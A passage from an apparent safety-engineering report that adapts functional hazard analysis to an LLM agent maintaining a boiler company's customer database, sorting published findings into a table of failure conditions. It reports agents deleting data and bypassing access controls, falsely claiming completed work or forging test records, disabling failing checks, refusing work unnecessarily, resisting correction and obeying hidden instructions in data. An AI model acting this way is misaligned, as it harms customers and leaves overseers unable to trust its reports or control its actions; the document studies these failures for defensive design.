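The Ministry uses six aspects to define failure conditions: normal performance, degraded performance, incorrect functioning, absence of function, human error and mistiming. Its example of incorrect functioning is a radar that transmits unexpectedly after a safety interlock fails. Its example of absence of function is a ship that can turn to port but not to starboard. Under the model, the ship's failure is also an absence, because each order to turn is a separate occasion, and an order to turn to starboard produces nothing.

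MIL-STD-1629A, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), requires analysts to examine each failure mode and output function against at least seven typical conditions. The U.S. Army's guidance lists seven ways software can cause failures while it is still running. SHARD, a University of York method for finding hazards in software designs, uses five words: omission, commission, early, late and value. It dates from a period when rising expectations of safety-critical computers were challenging the existing ways of assessing them, as Pumfrey (1999) observed in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*.

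A more recent list, for machine learning, comes from Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022). *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* adapts hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. In HAZOP, a team of experts combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "part of" with features of a process to imagine how the process might depart from its design. The adapted version, HILLS, gives some guide words new meanings, so that "less" refers to too little data rather than too little water or additive. It also adds five words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable".

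The table below sorts the lists under the four conditions. The placing is approximate, because most of the lists define their terms only briefly.

| List | Loss of function | Malfunction | Inadvertent activation | Erroneous output | Outside the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Loss of function | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction | – |
| UK Ministry of Defence | Absence of function | Degraded performance; too late | Inadvertent functioning; too early | Incorrect functioning | Normal performance; human error |
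| U.S. Department of Defense | Failure to operate when due; loss of output | Intermittent operation; failure to stop; failure during operation; degraded output | Premature operation | No separate entry | Other conditions unique to the system |
| U.S. Army | Not executing when commanded | Wrong time or order, if late; degraded function | Executing in the wrong state; wrong time or order, if early | Executing the wrong way | Irreversible actions that contribute to a hazard; inability to detect and recover from faults |
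| SHARD | Omission | Late | Commission; early | Value | – |
| HILLS | No | Part of; less; more | No separate entry | Wrong; invalid; incomplete | Perturbed; incapable |

The Department of Defense's list has no separate entry for wrong content, which is probably the most important condition for an agent, possibly because the standard was written for equipment and explicitly excludes software. An engineer could count a wrong house number as "degraded output", but it would look no worse than a correct one.

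SHARD comes closest to the four conditions, but its five words don't obviously cover an agent that stops halfway through a task, repeats it or never finishes. These are common enough possibilities in a system that runs in a loop, and the wider definition of malfunction covers them.

Some entries in the last column are not ways of failing. Whether an action is irreversible affects how bad the result is, so the analyst should consider it when rating severity. Human error is a cause of failure. Inability to detect faults is already in the boiler company's table, as a loss of the function "check its own work".

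Most of the new words in HILLS also concern causes. Qi and colleagues tried the method on an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera and an image-recognition model. They analysed the whole system, then the model's development, then its internal layers. At the whole-system level, "no action", caused for instance by missing camera data, could lead to an erratic course. At the development level, "wrong label" meant mislabelled training data, which could make the model less accurate. The researchers call such problems latent hazards because they cannot lead directly to an accident. In an FHA, these problems belong in the later search for causes, since the same failure condition could arise without them.

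"Perturbed", meaning that an outside attacker has altered the data, is a useful reminder to include attacks in that search, since aviation's method leaves them out. It does not need its own column in the FHA table. If a forged ticket causes the agent to change someone's address, the result is still an inadvertent activation, and the effect on the customer is the same as if the agent had misread a genuine ticket from somebody else.

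### One list for every function, or one for each?

*Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018) also adapts HAZOP, for a driverless vehicle that protects road workers on the hard shoulder of a motorway. It represents the vehicle's functions as a graph of skills and combines possible malfunctions with descriptions of the surrounding scene. Hawkins's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance on automated driving from a University of York programme, gives the separate keywords that Bagschik and colleagues used for perception, planning and action.

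| Type of function | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Perception | No; non-existent; erroneous; too large; too small |
| Planning | Not relevant; relevant (object, for example) not; conflicting; physically not possible |
| Action | Absent; wrong; unattended; too large; too small |

Specific keywords can help an analyst think of concrete failures. For the planning function, "erroneous output" suggests little, but "conflicting" might suggest a plan that merges two customer records and then tries to update the one that no longer exists. "Physically not possible" might suggest a plan to email a customer who has no email address.

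But separate lists can leave gaps that are hard to notice. None of the three lists above contains a word for lateness, although a vehicle that detects an obstacle too late may hit it. The planning list also has no word for making a plan when none was needed. Hawkins presents the keywords only as guidance and advises analysts to create others where necessary. He also says the success of HAZOP depends on how people interpret the guide words, and that there is little guidance on interpreting them for automated driving.

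Longer lists also give analysts more chances to disagree. Qi and colleagues call the selection of guide words "arguably a quite subjective activity", because experts may use different words with similar meanings for the same cause. This affects their own method, which matches words across levels to work out how problems are connected. Other analyses of driving functions use different lists, such as the seven guide words in a US study of lane centring and STPA's four types of unsafe control action.

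It seems best to use the four conditions for every function and add specific prompts under erroneous output, where functions differ most. For perceiving, the prompts could be "missed", "invented" and "misread". For planning, they could be "irrelevant", "conflicting", "impossible" and "beyond the limits". The four conditions ensure that the analyst considers each kind of failure, so a poor choice of prompts only makes one cell less detailed.

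Three cases in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) suggest that the four conditions are broad enough. The original table labels all three "malfunction", but each fits one of the four. In the first, the vehicle does not carry out an "intended and permitted" change to a safe halt. This is a loss of function, and "intended" and "permitted" match the two parts of the trigger, a call and an authorisation. In the second, the vehicle drives without radio communication. This is also a loss of function, although according to the analysis it poses no hazard, because the vehicle can still detect lane markings and obstacles. In the third, the vehicle exceeds its maximum speed of 12 kilometres per hour. This is an erroneous output because the speed itself is unacceptable.

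### A refusal, a partly completed task and a confident guess

Language-model agents often refuse requests. If a ticket asks the boiler company's agent to change a neighbour's address, the sender has no authority, so the trigger is false and the agent is correct to refuse. It only has to tell the staff. If a customer asks to change her own address and the agent refuses because the message resembles a scam, the trigger is true and no correction follows. This is a loss of function, even if the agent's explanation sounds sensible. In the planning row, the same refusal is an erroneous output, because an acceptable plan would either make the change or ask the staff.

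The table records a cautious refusal as a loss of function, and accepting a change from an impostor as inadvertent activation of the same function. Recording only losses would encourage reckless agents. Comparing the effects of both failures helps the company decide how cautious the agent should be, which it could not do if refusals counted as safe by definition.

Partly completed tasks need more care to classify because they can be either malfunctions or erroneous outputs. Suppose a staff member asks the agent to mark 50 recall letters as answered. If the agent marks 30 correctly and then stops, the event is a malfunction, and someone can finish the job. If the agent merges two records and copies everything except the mark for an open safety recall, the event is an erroneous output because the merged record is itself unacceptable. This error is also harder to fix because the record looks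 complete and the missing mark may exist only in a backup.

In either case, the analyst should consider the agent's report separately. If the agent tells the staff that it marked 30 of the 50 letters, the communicating function has worked. If it reports that the job is done, the communicating function has produced an erroneous output in addition to the original malfunction, and nobody knows that 20 letters remain.

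The hardest case is a confident guess that may be right. Suppose two customers called J. Smith live on the same street, and a ticket doesn't show which one sent it. The agent picks one and reports that it has updated the record. If it chose the wrong customer, the functions of perceiving and correcting the record have both produced erroneous outputs, but if it chose the right one, the database is correct and no customer has suffered.

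Whether a lucky guess counts as an erroneous output depends on how the analyst defines A(x), the set of acceptable contents for perceiving. If A(x) contains whatever turns out to be true, a lucky guess is correct. It is better to define A(x) by what the available information supports. An acceptable output must then convey that the sender could be either customer, and choosing one without mentioning the doubt is an erroneous output even if the choice is right. The output "probably the Smith at number 4, please confirm" would be within A(x).

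Under this definition, every guess counts as a failure, even a correct one. If the two customers were equally likely to have sent the ticket, a test that checked only the final record would pass about half the guesses. Applying the stricter definition takes more work, because the person judging the test has to examine what the agent had read as well as what it did.

### Detected and undetected failures

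An undetected failure, which the FAA calls latent, is one that neither the system nor its operators notice when it occurs. The braking example showed that the same loss can have milder effects when the crew knows about it, so the analyst should consider a detected and an undetected version of each of the four conditions.

Under FAA guidance, an analyst can give a failure a milder rating because the crew can respond to it, but must check that the crew can detect the failure and act in time. The analyst must also consider the effects if the crew responds late or not at all. The FAA adds that crew action should not replace appropriate system design.

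For an agent, the analyst should therefore record who learns of a detected failure and when. Suppose that the boiler company's agent enters a wrong address at 7 pm on Friday, notices the mistake, cannot correct it and sends a report within 15 minutes. At 6 pm on Sunday, the scheduling system copies the wrong address for Monday's visits. The staff read the report at 8 am on Monday, 61 hours after the mistake. The report came too late to protect the Monday appointment, so the analyst should rate this failure at least as severely as an undetected one.

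Undetected failures can also become harder to reverse with time. The FAA defines "exposure time" as the period between when an item was last known to be working properly and when it is next known to be. This period matters at the boiler company because backups are kept for only 30 days. If someone discovers within that time that a merger has removed a recall mark, the company can restore the mark. After that, the company may have no record that the household's boiler is dangerous.

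Some undetected failures do no harm until something else goes wrong. Under the Department of Defense's standard, the analyst normally treats each failure as the only one in the system. If a failure is undetectable, the analyst must also work out whether a second failure combined with it could have catastrophic or critical results. For example, if the boiler company's checking function has failed silently, then after the first bad command the staff receive a report that everything went well.

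Splitting every condition into detected and undetected versions doubles the boiler company's table from 40 rows to 80. The analyst can merge the two versions wherever detection doesn't change the effect. If time is short, the analyst should probably start with the undetected versions of inadvertent activation and erroneous output. People tend to notice a loss because they are waiting for a result, but they are less likely to notice a change nobody requested or a wrong address in work that looks finished.

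## Filling in the table for perceiving, planning, tool calling and communicating

The boiler company's agent has six inner functions. Four of them (perceiving, planning, tool calling and communicating) handle a ticket from its arrival to the report to staff. Pairing each of these with the four failure conditions gives sixteen cells. For each cell, the analyst describes what the failure looks like in the agent, how it would show in a log and what it does to the customer database. The analyst also needs to do this for checking and stopping, and rates the severity of each cell later.

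### The sixteen cells

The program around the model can log the time and content of every text the model receives, every tool call and its result, and every outgoing message. The database keeps its own record of the commands it runs. The company should also require the agent to write a short account of each ticket, and then a plan, before it runs a command. Otherwise, perceiving and planning may leave nothing in the log to examine.

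| Failure condition | In the agent | In the log | In the customer database |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceive** | | | |
| Loss of function | Does not read a ticket, attachment or tool result | An attachment or result that the agent never opens | A customer's new address is in an attached letter, and the old address stays in her record |
| Malfunction | Reads only part, or reads too late | A search result with more pages, and no request for them | A search finds 45 households on a misspelt street; the agent reads the first 20, and 25 keep the wrong name |
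| Inadvertent activation | Treats data as a request, or opens records that no task needs | A "request" that comes from a record or note | An old note in a record reads "recall done, clear the mark", and the agent clears it |
| Erroneous output | Misreads the content | An account that differs from its source | The agent takes a list of households that ignored a recall letter for the list of those that answered |
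| **Plan** | | | |
| Loss of function | Makes no plan and asks no question | A ticket with an account but no plan after it | A customer's request stays open, and nobody knows that it needs attention |
| Malfunction | Plans too late, or keeps replanning | Several plans for one ticket, with no command between them | Two emails give different flat numbers, and the agent redrafts its plan until after 6 pm |
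| Inadvertent activation | Takes on a goal that nobody set | A plan that matches no ticket or instruction | While correcting one phone number, the agent decides to reformat all 60,000 |
| Erroneous output | Chooses wrong steps, or the right steps in the wrong order | A plan that does not meet the request, or a step that undoes a later one | In an approved merger, the agent plans to remove the older record before copying its recall mark |
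| **Call tools** | | | |
| Loss of function | Does not run a command that the plan requires | A planned step with no completed command | The database is briefly offline, and the agent never retries an address change |
| Malfunction | Runs a command late, or more than once | Two identical commands for one planned step | A service contract runs for two extra years instead of one |
| Inadvertent activation | Runs a command that nobody asked for | A command with no planned step, or without approval | A duplicate record blocks an update, so the agent deletes it |
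| Erroneous output | Runs a planned command with wrong details | A command whose record, field or value differs from the plan | The command omits the customer number, and every household gets one family's address |
| **Communicate** | | | |
| Loss of function | Does not report a problem | A refused or failed command with no message after it | The database refuses a change of bank details, nobody tells the staff, and the customer's next payment fails |
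| Malfunction | Warns too late | More than 15 minutes between the problem and the message | At 5:30 pm the agent cannot tell which flat an engineer should visit; it asks at 6:10 pm, when the staff have gone |
| Inadvertent activation | Sends information that nobody should receive | A recipient who is not on the staff list | The agent copies its report, with a customer's new address, to a former partner who sent the ticket |
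| Erroneous output | Makes a false statement, such as a false claim of completion | A report of success with no successful command before it | The staff believe that an address is correct, although the command failed |

An ordinary program could search the log for many of these signs, such as a planned step with no command after it or a command with no planned step before it. It would usually miss an erroneous output, so somebody has to compare the output with its source.

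### Where the measurements come from

Three studies provide most of the measured evidence. None of the researchers used these sixteen cells, so sorting their findings into the table is an adaptation.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, studied coding assistants, agents that edit files and run commands for programmers. They collected 16,586 problem reports from the public issue trackers of 13 projects. Three language models narrowed these down to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as real safety failures during ordinary use. With help from 185 research papers, the researchers defined 33 types of risk. An incident can belong to several types, so the percentages add up to more than 100. They are shares of reported incidents, so they don't measure how often an agent fails. The researchers add that severe, visible failures are overrepresented in issue trackers, and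 that most of the incidents come from a few popular tools, such as Claude Code.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* tested 12 models in 1,072 simulated scenarios, 67 for each of 16 risk subcategories. In each run, a second language model played a person who pressed the agent to overstep its limits and changed tactics in response to the agent's actions. A judge, usually the model GPT-5.4, labelled the whole run safe or unsafe. Human reviewers agreed with the judge's label in 78.1% of comparisons. On average, 47.1% of runs were labelled unsafe, but the share ranged from under 10% for two Claude models to over 80% for Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024. These figures describe behaviour under deliberate pressure, which most tickets at the boiler company would not involve.

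*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks with real tools, including a file system, a command line, a web browser and a chat channel to simulated colleagues. Among runs that reached the risky part of the task, between 49% and 73% were unsafe, depending on the model. When the user's request was innocent and no simulated colleague took part, the range was 50% to 86%. The researchers wrote these tasks so that an agent could finish them unsafely by overlooking a subtle cue, so the result does not mean that most innocent requests end badly.

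### Perceiving

A loss of perceiving is easy to overlook because an agent that skips reading something can often finish the job anyway. In one task by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, a script contained a hidden command to delete files, which an agent could discover only by opening the script before running it. Only Claude opened it first, and most of the models ran it unread. The researchers do not give a separate rate for skipped reading.

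There is even less evidence for partial reading, although the opportunities for it are common. Search tools often return long results one page at a time, and a program may cut off a text that is too long for the model. In the table's example, every household the agent read about is on the misspelt street, so the event is a malfunction. If the agent had written that the street has only 20 households, that statement would be false, and the analyst should also record an erroneous output.

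It can be hard to decide whether treating data as an instruction is an inadvertent activation or an erroneous output. A workable rule is to check whether anyone with authority made a request. If nobody did and the agent found one in a note or an attachment, the failure is an inadvertent activation, because perceiving produced a request when there was none. If somebody did and the agent misunderstood the request, the failure is an erroneous output.

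The closest measurement is the "inducement vulnerability" subcategory in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, where 64.7% of runs were unsafe. This subcategory covers both instructions hidden in outside material and persuasion by the user over several turns, so the rate for hidden instructions alone could be quite different.

Reading data that the task doesn't need belongs in the same cell. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked an agent to find out why a service was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for passwords and keys, found some in a settings file and put them into a command that exposed them in an outside company's logs. The boiler company's agent has access to 60,000 records but needs only a few for any ticket, so the log should show which records it opened as well as which it changed.

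Of the four conditions, misreading has the strongest evidence. The highest unsafe rate in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, 77.9%, was for "misleading context vulnerability", in which the agent relies on a false or outdated summary although it could check the original records. Explicit safety warnings in the agent's instructions reduced unsafe behaviour in most areas, but for most models they had little effect on the group of risks that includes this one. A written reminder to read carefully is therefore unlikely to be enough.

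Among the coding incidents, 89 involved "contextual forgetting", where the agent lost track of the current state of the work or of earlier instructions. In one, the agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file instead of the live code, concluded that a working sign-in system was broken, and proposed to delete and rebuild it. Al Hasan and Biswas counted 22 such reports in September 2025 and 5 in January 2026. They suggest that newer models able to take in longer texts may explain the fall, but they could not confirm this because the reports do not consistently include the model version.

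### Planning

Having no plan is probably the least studied condition. The agent may read a ticket and do nothing, which looks like an ordinary backlog, or it may run a command straight away. Running a command straight away is harmless when the command happens to be right, but it leaves the checking function with no plan to compare with the database.

A written plan also helps only if the agent follows it. Al Hasan and Biswas found 34 incidents of "inconsistency", in which an agent's explanation contradicted its code or described behaviour the code did not have. The analyst should therefore treat the written plan as evidence about planning, and rely on the database's record to find out what the agent did.

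Endless replanning appears only rarely in the data. The coding study contains two incidents of "execution looping", in which the agent repeats failed tool calls without stopping. That count is probably too low, because the researchers merged reports of infinite loops into "resource exhaustion", which has 14 incidents. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which catalogues AI harms from social media comments, also includes runaway loops and the large bills they can cause, but gives no rates for its categories. At the boiler company, a time or cost limit would end the loop but leave the ticket incomplete, so the customer would still experience a loss of function.

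A goal that nobody set is different from a poor answer to a real request. The "objective drift" subcategory in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, in which 67.7% of runs were unsafe, mixes the two. In one run, the agent was asked to recommend cheap office headsets that met a support team's needs. Under pressure to consider reliability and professional appearance, it made an expensive brand its main recommendation. Because the recommendation was requested, this is an erroneous output. The coding study has a better example of the inadvertent condition, in which an agent that was supposed to migrate a service also reorganised the workspace and broke connections between its parts.

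A plan with its steps in the wrong order counts as an erroneous output rather than a malfunction, even if each step is correct, because the order is part of the plan's content. *AgentDoG* has a similar entry, "improper action sequencing", but does not report a measured frequency for it.

Other erroneous plans meet the request but cause harm elsewhere. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, "negative side effects" had an unsafe rate of 61.9%. Al Hasan and Biswas found 13 cases of "evasive repair", where the agent removes a warning without fixing its cause. In one case, the agent responded to an error by turning the failing check into a comment, so the check no longer ran. If a mismatched serial number stopped the boiler company's agent from saving a record, the agent could similarly plan to blank the serial number. The record would save, but the company could no longer match the boiler to a recall.

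Unnecessary refusals also count as erroneous planning. The coding study has 12 such incidents. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* measured refusals in a subset of 2,688 runs, using a different judge to identify cases where the agent stopped although a safe way forward existed.

| Model | Unsafe runs | Unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 0.9% | 17.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 3.6% | 25.9% |
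| GLM-5.1 | 16.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.9% | 1.8% |
| All 12 models | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two Claude models were the safest and also refused unnecessarily most often. Even so, they made at least partial progress on more than half of the tasks, compared with 16.5% for Llama-3.3-70B.

### Tool calling

Safety studies tend to discard losses of function. According to the automated judge used by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, between 35% and 49% of tasks ended before the agent reached the risky part, typically because it could not log in, navigate a website or use a tool correctly. Leaving these runs out of the unsafe rates, as the researchers did, makes sense for a study of dangerous behaviour, but for a hazard table the runs are the best available evidence on calls that an agent needed to make and didn't complete.

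The true share is probably lower. In a sample of runs by GPT-4o, the judge counted 42.4% as early failures, while human reviewers counted only 20.7%, because the judge mistook temporary error messages for failed tasks. The figure also combines failures to call tools with failures to read what the tools returned.

Repeated calls are hard to avoid because an agent cannot always tell whether a command worked. Suppose a staff member asks it to extend a service contract by a year. The database makes the change, but its confirmation gets lost. After a minute without an answer, the agent sends the same command again, and the customer gets two extra years instead of one. This is a malfunction because each command would have been acceptable by itself. The company can make the repeat harmless by having the agent set a fixed end date, since setting the same date again changes nothing.

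None of the three studies gives a rate for repeated or timed-out calls. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* uses simulated tools and acknowledges that they cannot fully reproduce the unreliability of real ones.

Unrequested tool calls are the best-documented failure in this row. Al Hasan and Biswas classified 134 incidents, or 24.5%, as "destructive operations", meaning commands that permanently delete data, code or system files without authorisation. In one eight-hour session, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that did not work. Another 100 incidents were "authorisation bypasses", in which an agent got around an access control, for example by changing files outside the folder it was allowed to use. Public reports rarely include the agent's internal records, so readers often cannot tell whether the unauthorised command was already in the plan.

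Authorisation can also be unclear in the conversation itself. In a run from *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the user asked for a list of old files that might free up space. In the next message, the user then told the agent to remove the largest and least-used batch without confirming each item, and the agent did so. The judge called this unsafe because the scenario required explicit confirmation of the exact files. Without that rule, many people would say the user had authorised the deletion. The boiler company should use the authority column to settle such questions before the agent faces them.

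Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which a fired employee asked models to make a private code repository public and several complied. This is very close to the boiler company's situation, where anyone can send a ticket.

Wrong arguments are surprisingly uncommon in the incident reports. The coding study includes 10 incidents in which an agent called functions or queried tables that did not exist, and 9 in which it misused real ones. In 10 more, it damaged data without deleting it. A fault in the agent's own file-writing tool caused one of these by stripping information from special characters. The counts may be low because a badly formed command often produces an immediate error, which the agent can correct before anyone files a report.

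A valid command with the wrong details gives no such warning. If the boiler company's agent leaves out the part of an update command that selects one customer, the database will change all 60,000 records and report success. The agent ran a single command, as planned, so the condition is an erroneous output. If it had run 60,000 separate commands, the analyst would record the unplanned ones as inadvertent activations. The effect on customers would be the same, but a rule that compares the number of commands with the number of planned steps would detect only the inadvertent activations.

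### Communicating

Silence about a problem is hard to study because there is no message to examine, and it can last for months. In one coding incident, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte dataset, and the agent chose a large business database at $375 a month without mentioning the cost. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. If nobody had asked the agent to report costs, this was a gap in the specification rather than a loss of communicating.

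None of the three studies measures late warnings. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* counts conversation turns rather than minutes, so a warning that came an hour late would look the same as a prompt one.

For disclosure to the wrong person, Al Hasan and Biswas found 44 incidents of "secrets leakage", though some involve models repeating private material from their training data, which is less relevant to a database agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found unsafe behaviour in 45% to 70% of tasks that used the chat channel, and privacy breaches were among the worst risk categories. The agents often shared sensitive information without checking who was asking. In one task, login problems sometimes prevented GPT-4o from downloading a confidential document, but when the download worked, it passed the document on without any check. Poor tool use had masked this disclosure failure, so a more capable model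 could disclose more.

False reports of completed work appear often in the coding study, under three names.

| Type | What the agent does | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Claims to have done something, with no evidence that it did | 86 |
| Fabrication | Also forges evidence, such as a record of tests | 53 |
| False assurance | Confidently presents flawed or unchecked work as sound | 50 |

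Al Hasan and Biswas use these words to describe what the agent wrote and make no claim about its intentions. Their combined figure of 189 incidents is the sum of the three rows, so some incidents may be counted more than once, because one incident can have several labels.

In a typical case, a developer told an agent to add new code and change nothing else. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer complained, the agent falsely claimed that it had reversed the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences. In another incident, an agent that had caused a crash invented a history of earlier code changes to explain it.

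The boiler company should therefore compare each claim of success with the database's own record of commands, because it cannot verify a report by asking the agent for proof. The agent must not be able to edit that record. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend something similar for coding tools, with command records and file comparisons as the evidence.

### Which cells have evidence

The table below sorts the studies' categories into the sixteen cells. The incident counts come from Al Hasan and Biswas, and the percentages of runs come from *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. The percentage of tasks and the single test task come from Vijayvargiya and colleagues. Incident counts, percentages of runs and percentages of tasks are not comparable.

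| Function | Loss of function | Malfunction | Inadvertent activation | Erroneous output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | One test task, no rate | No data | Inducement vulnerability, 64.7% of runs | Misleading context, 77.9% of runs; contextual forgetting, 89 incidents |
| Plan | No data | Execution looping, 2 incidents | Objective drift, 67.7% of runs (partly) | Negative side effects, 61.9% of runs; evasive repair, 13 incidents; false refusal, 12 incidents |
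| Call tools | Early failures, 35–49% of tasks (partly) | No data | Destructive operations, 134 incidents; authorisation bypass, 100 incidents | Invented functions, 10 incidents; misused functions, 9 incidents; data corruption, 10 incidents |
| Communicate | One incident, no rate | No data | Secrets leakage, 44 incidents (partly) | Deception, 86 incidents; fabrication, 53 incidents; false assurance, 50 incidents |

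Most of the evidence is in the two right-hand columns, partly because of what researchers and users look for. People report deleted files and false claims because they are shocking, but they rarely think a ticket that waits an extra hour is worth reporting. The empty cells therefore don't show how likely those failures are. The boiler company can fill some of them from its own log, which covers 200 tickets a day, or about 6,000 a month. A simple program can count the repeated commands and late messages.

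The largest category in the coding study, "constraint and instruction violations", has no clear place in the table because it shows only that an agent broke a rule, not which function failed. It contains 221 of the 547 incidents, or 40.4%. If an agent changes a file after someone told it not to, there are three possible failures, each needing a different remedy: it may have failed to read the instruction (perceiving), read it but made a plan that ignored it (planning), or made a good plan but run a different command (tool calling).

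The eight risk categories used by Vijayvargiya and colleagues fit the table badly for another reason. Most of them, including privacy breaches, data loss and financial loss, are consequences. They would help an analyst fill in the effects column, but a failure in almost any of the sixteen cells could lead to a financial loss. The researchers' separate results for each tool are easier to assign to cells.

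"Long-horizon instability", where small errors build up over many steps, is a path through several cells of the table. Its unsafe rate was 71.5% in runs of up to four turns. In a separate comparison on 35 scenarios, the number of unsafe runs rose from 22 to 28 when the limit increased from four turns to ten. The number for objective drift stayed at 22 of 35.

Some subcategories of *ForesightSafety-SAGE* belong to other functions. Interruption failure, for example, is a loss of the stopping function. For two more subcategories, resistance to correction and difficulty in tracing responsibility, the rate depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 placed both among the lower rates, while Llama-4-Maverick, judging the same runs, gave them 84.7% and 85.0%, its highest rates. An analyst should not use either figure without reading some of the runs.

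Several incident types in the coding study concern the quality of the finished code, including insecure programming (41 incidents) and poor overall design (25). These are erroneous outputs of the outward function "write code", and the boiler company's agent has no equivalent.

### How a failure changes as it moves through the agent

Each inner function uses the result of an earlier one, so the same mistake can look different from one row to the next. For the recall letters in the first table, for example, a staff member sends the agent a spreadsheet and asks it to mark the answered letters. One tab lists the households that replied and another lists 40 that did not, and the agent reads the wrong tab.

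| Function | What happens | Failure condition |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The agent takes 40 households that ignored the letter for households that answered | Erroneous output |
| Plan | It plans to mark 40 letters as answered, which is within the 50-record limit | None |
| Call tools | It runs 40 commands, once each, on the planned records | None |
| Check its own work | It compares the database with the plan and finds no difference | None |
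| Communicate | It reports, truthfully, that it has marked 40 letters as answered | None |
| Make other changes that staff request | The wrong 40 households now appear to have answered | Erroneous output |

Here the analyst judges each inner function by the input it received, so the commands count as correctly executed even though they are wrong. If the company stops sending letters to households that have answered, the recall process has a loss of function for 40 homes.

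This way of judging has the advantage that one mistake counts once among the inner functions, which shows the company where to put a safeguard. Its disadvantage is that four rows look healthy while a dangerous error passes through them. The analyst should therefore note beside each cell what it would cause in the next function. Some of the changes are less obvious than a misreading:

| Failure | What it becomes |
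|---|---|
| Planning: no plan, and the agent acts at once | Tool calling: a command that no plan called for (inadvertent activation) |
| Planning: endless replanning (malfunction) | Tool calling: no command runs before the time limit (loss of function) |
| Perceiving: a confirmation never arrives (loss of function) | Tool calling: the agent repeats the command (malfunction) |
| Tool calling: a command fails (loss of function) | Communicating: the agent reports success anyway (erroneous output) |

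*Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes one such path in general terms: a hallucination becomes an incorrect tool call and then influences later steps. A run from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* shows that the path can also pass through the user. The agent had to prepare a status update for a building permit. A summary stated that all inspections had passed, but the inspection records showed that the fire-safety check still had to be repeated. The agent opened the records and then wrote that it had found no discrepancy. The model playing the user replied that, if the check had found nothing, the agent should update the permit now. The agent closed the permit, stating that every inspection had passed.

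By the last step, the agent had an instruction from a user that looked reasonable but was based on the agent's own false report. The analyst cannot tell from the log alone whether the agent misread the records or read them correctly and misreported them, and so should consider both cells. At the boiler company, a staff member who trusts a wrong report could similarly approve the next change, and the approval would make the resulting command look authorised.

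A check that compares each step only with the step before it would miss both the permit error and the recall error. To catch them, the company has to compare the final change with the original source, such as the ticket, the spreadsheet or the inspection record. The company can also make the agent's reports easier to question. Staff have no reason to check a report that says "marked 40 letters as answered", but somebody probably would if it said "marked the 40 households on the 'no reply' tab as answered".

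## Judging how severe each failure condition is

The boiler company's agent might mark the wrong 40 households as having answered a recall letter, or it might extend one service contract a year too long. These failures don't deserve the same effort, so the company rates their severity to decide where to put its work. The FAA defines five severity classes by a failure's effects on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else.

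| Class | Aircraft | Crew | Passengers and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect | No extra work | Inconvenience |
| Minor | Slightly lower safety margins or capability | Slightly more work | Physical discomfort |
| Major | Significantly lower margins or capability | Discomfort, or significantly more work | Distress, possibly injuries |
| Hazardous | Much lower margins or capability | Too much work or distress to do their tasks reliably | Serious or fatal injury to a small number |
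| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | Multiple deaths |

"Multiple" means two or more. The highest class also includes any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, unless other FAA guidance makes an exception. Every class except "no safety effect" has a limit on how often the failure may happen, and the limit gets stricter as severity rises.

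To choose the severity class, the analyst assumes the failure has happened and works out its effects, regardless of how likely it is. The class also doesn't depend on whether regulations require the equipment. The failure of a required aircraft system, such as a transponder, may be only minor, while the failure of an optional automatic flight system can be catastrophic. Similarly, a company that installs an agent purely for convenience may have to rate some of the agent's failures as severe.

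The FAA requires analysts to consider the circumstances of a failure when they judge its severity. Intensifying factors, such as bad weather, a long flight or a great distance to the nearest alternative airport, make the effect worse. Alleviating factors, such as another system that still performs a similar function, make it less severe. Analysts need to combine only factors that can be expected to occur together. At the boiler company, winter and Friday evenings are both intensifying factors, and they coincide every year, so the analyst should rate a missed heating repair as if it happened on a Friday evening in January.

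### A scale for agents

The FAA's classes mainly describe injuries, workload and the condition of an aircraft, whereas most harm from a database agent is financial, informational or legal. *System Safety* (2012), the U.S. Department of Defense standard also known as MIL-STD-882E, provides a precedent for rating financial loss. Its top category covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of more than $10 million, according to slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA). Another NDIA presentation lists a loss of $1 million to $10 million as "critical", $100,000 to $1 million as "marginal", and anything less as "negligible".

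These amounts may suit a weapons programme, but a family that lost $5,000 would not call it negligible. For an agent, it is better to ask what the loss means to the person who bears it. The following scale is an adaptation and does not belong to any standard. It has four inputs, and the analyst considers them in this order:

1. **Authority.** What could the agent change or disclose, counting only the limits that something other than the agent enforces?
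2. **Time to detection.** How long would it take for somebody who can act to learn of the failure?
3. **People affected.** How many people would the failure have reached by then?
4. **Reversibility.** What could the company still put right?

Authority and time to detection affect the rating only by determining how far the harm spreads and how much of it becomes permanent, so adding all four inputs together would count the same harm twice. The analyst uses authority and time to detection to answer the last two questions and then finds the class in this table.

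| What remains after the company has put right what it can | Up to 50 households | More than 50 households |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | No safety effect | Minor |
| A loss that the company can repair or repay in full | Minor | Major |
| A lasting loss of money, privacy or legal rights | Major | Hazardous |
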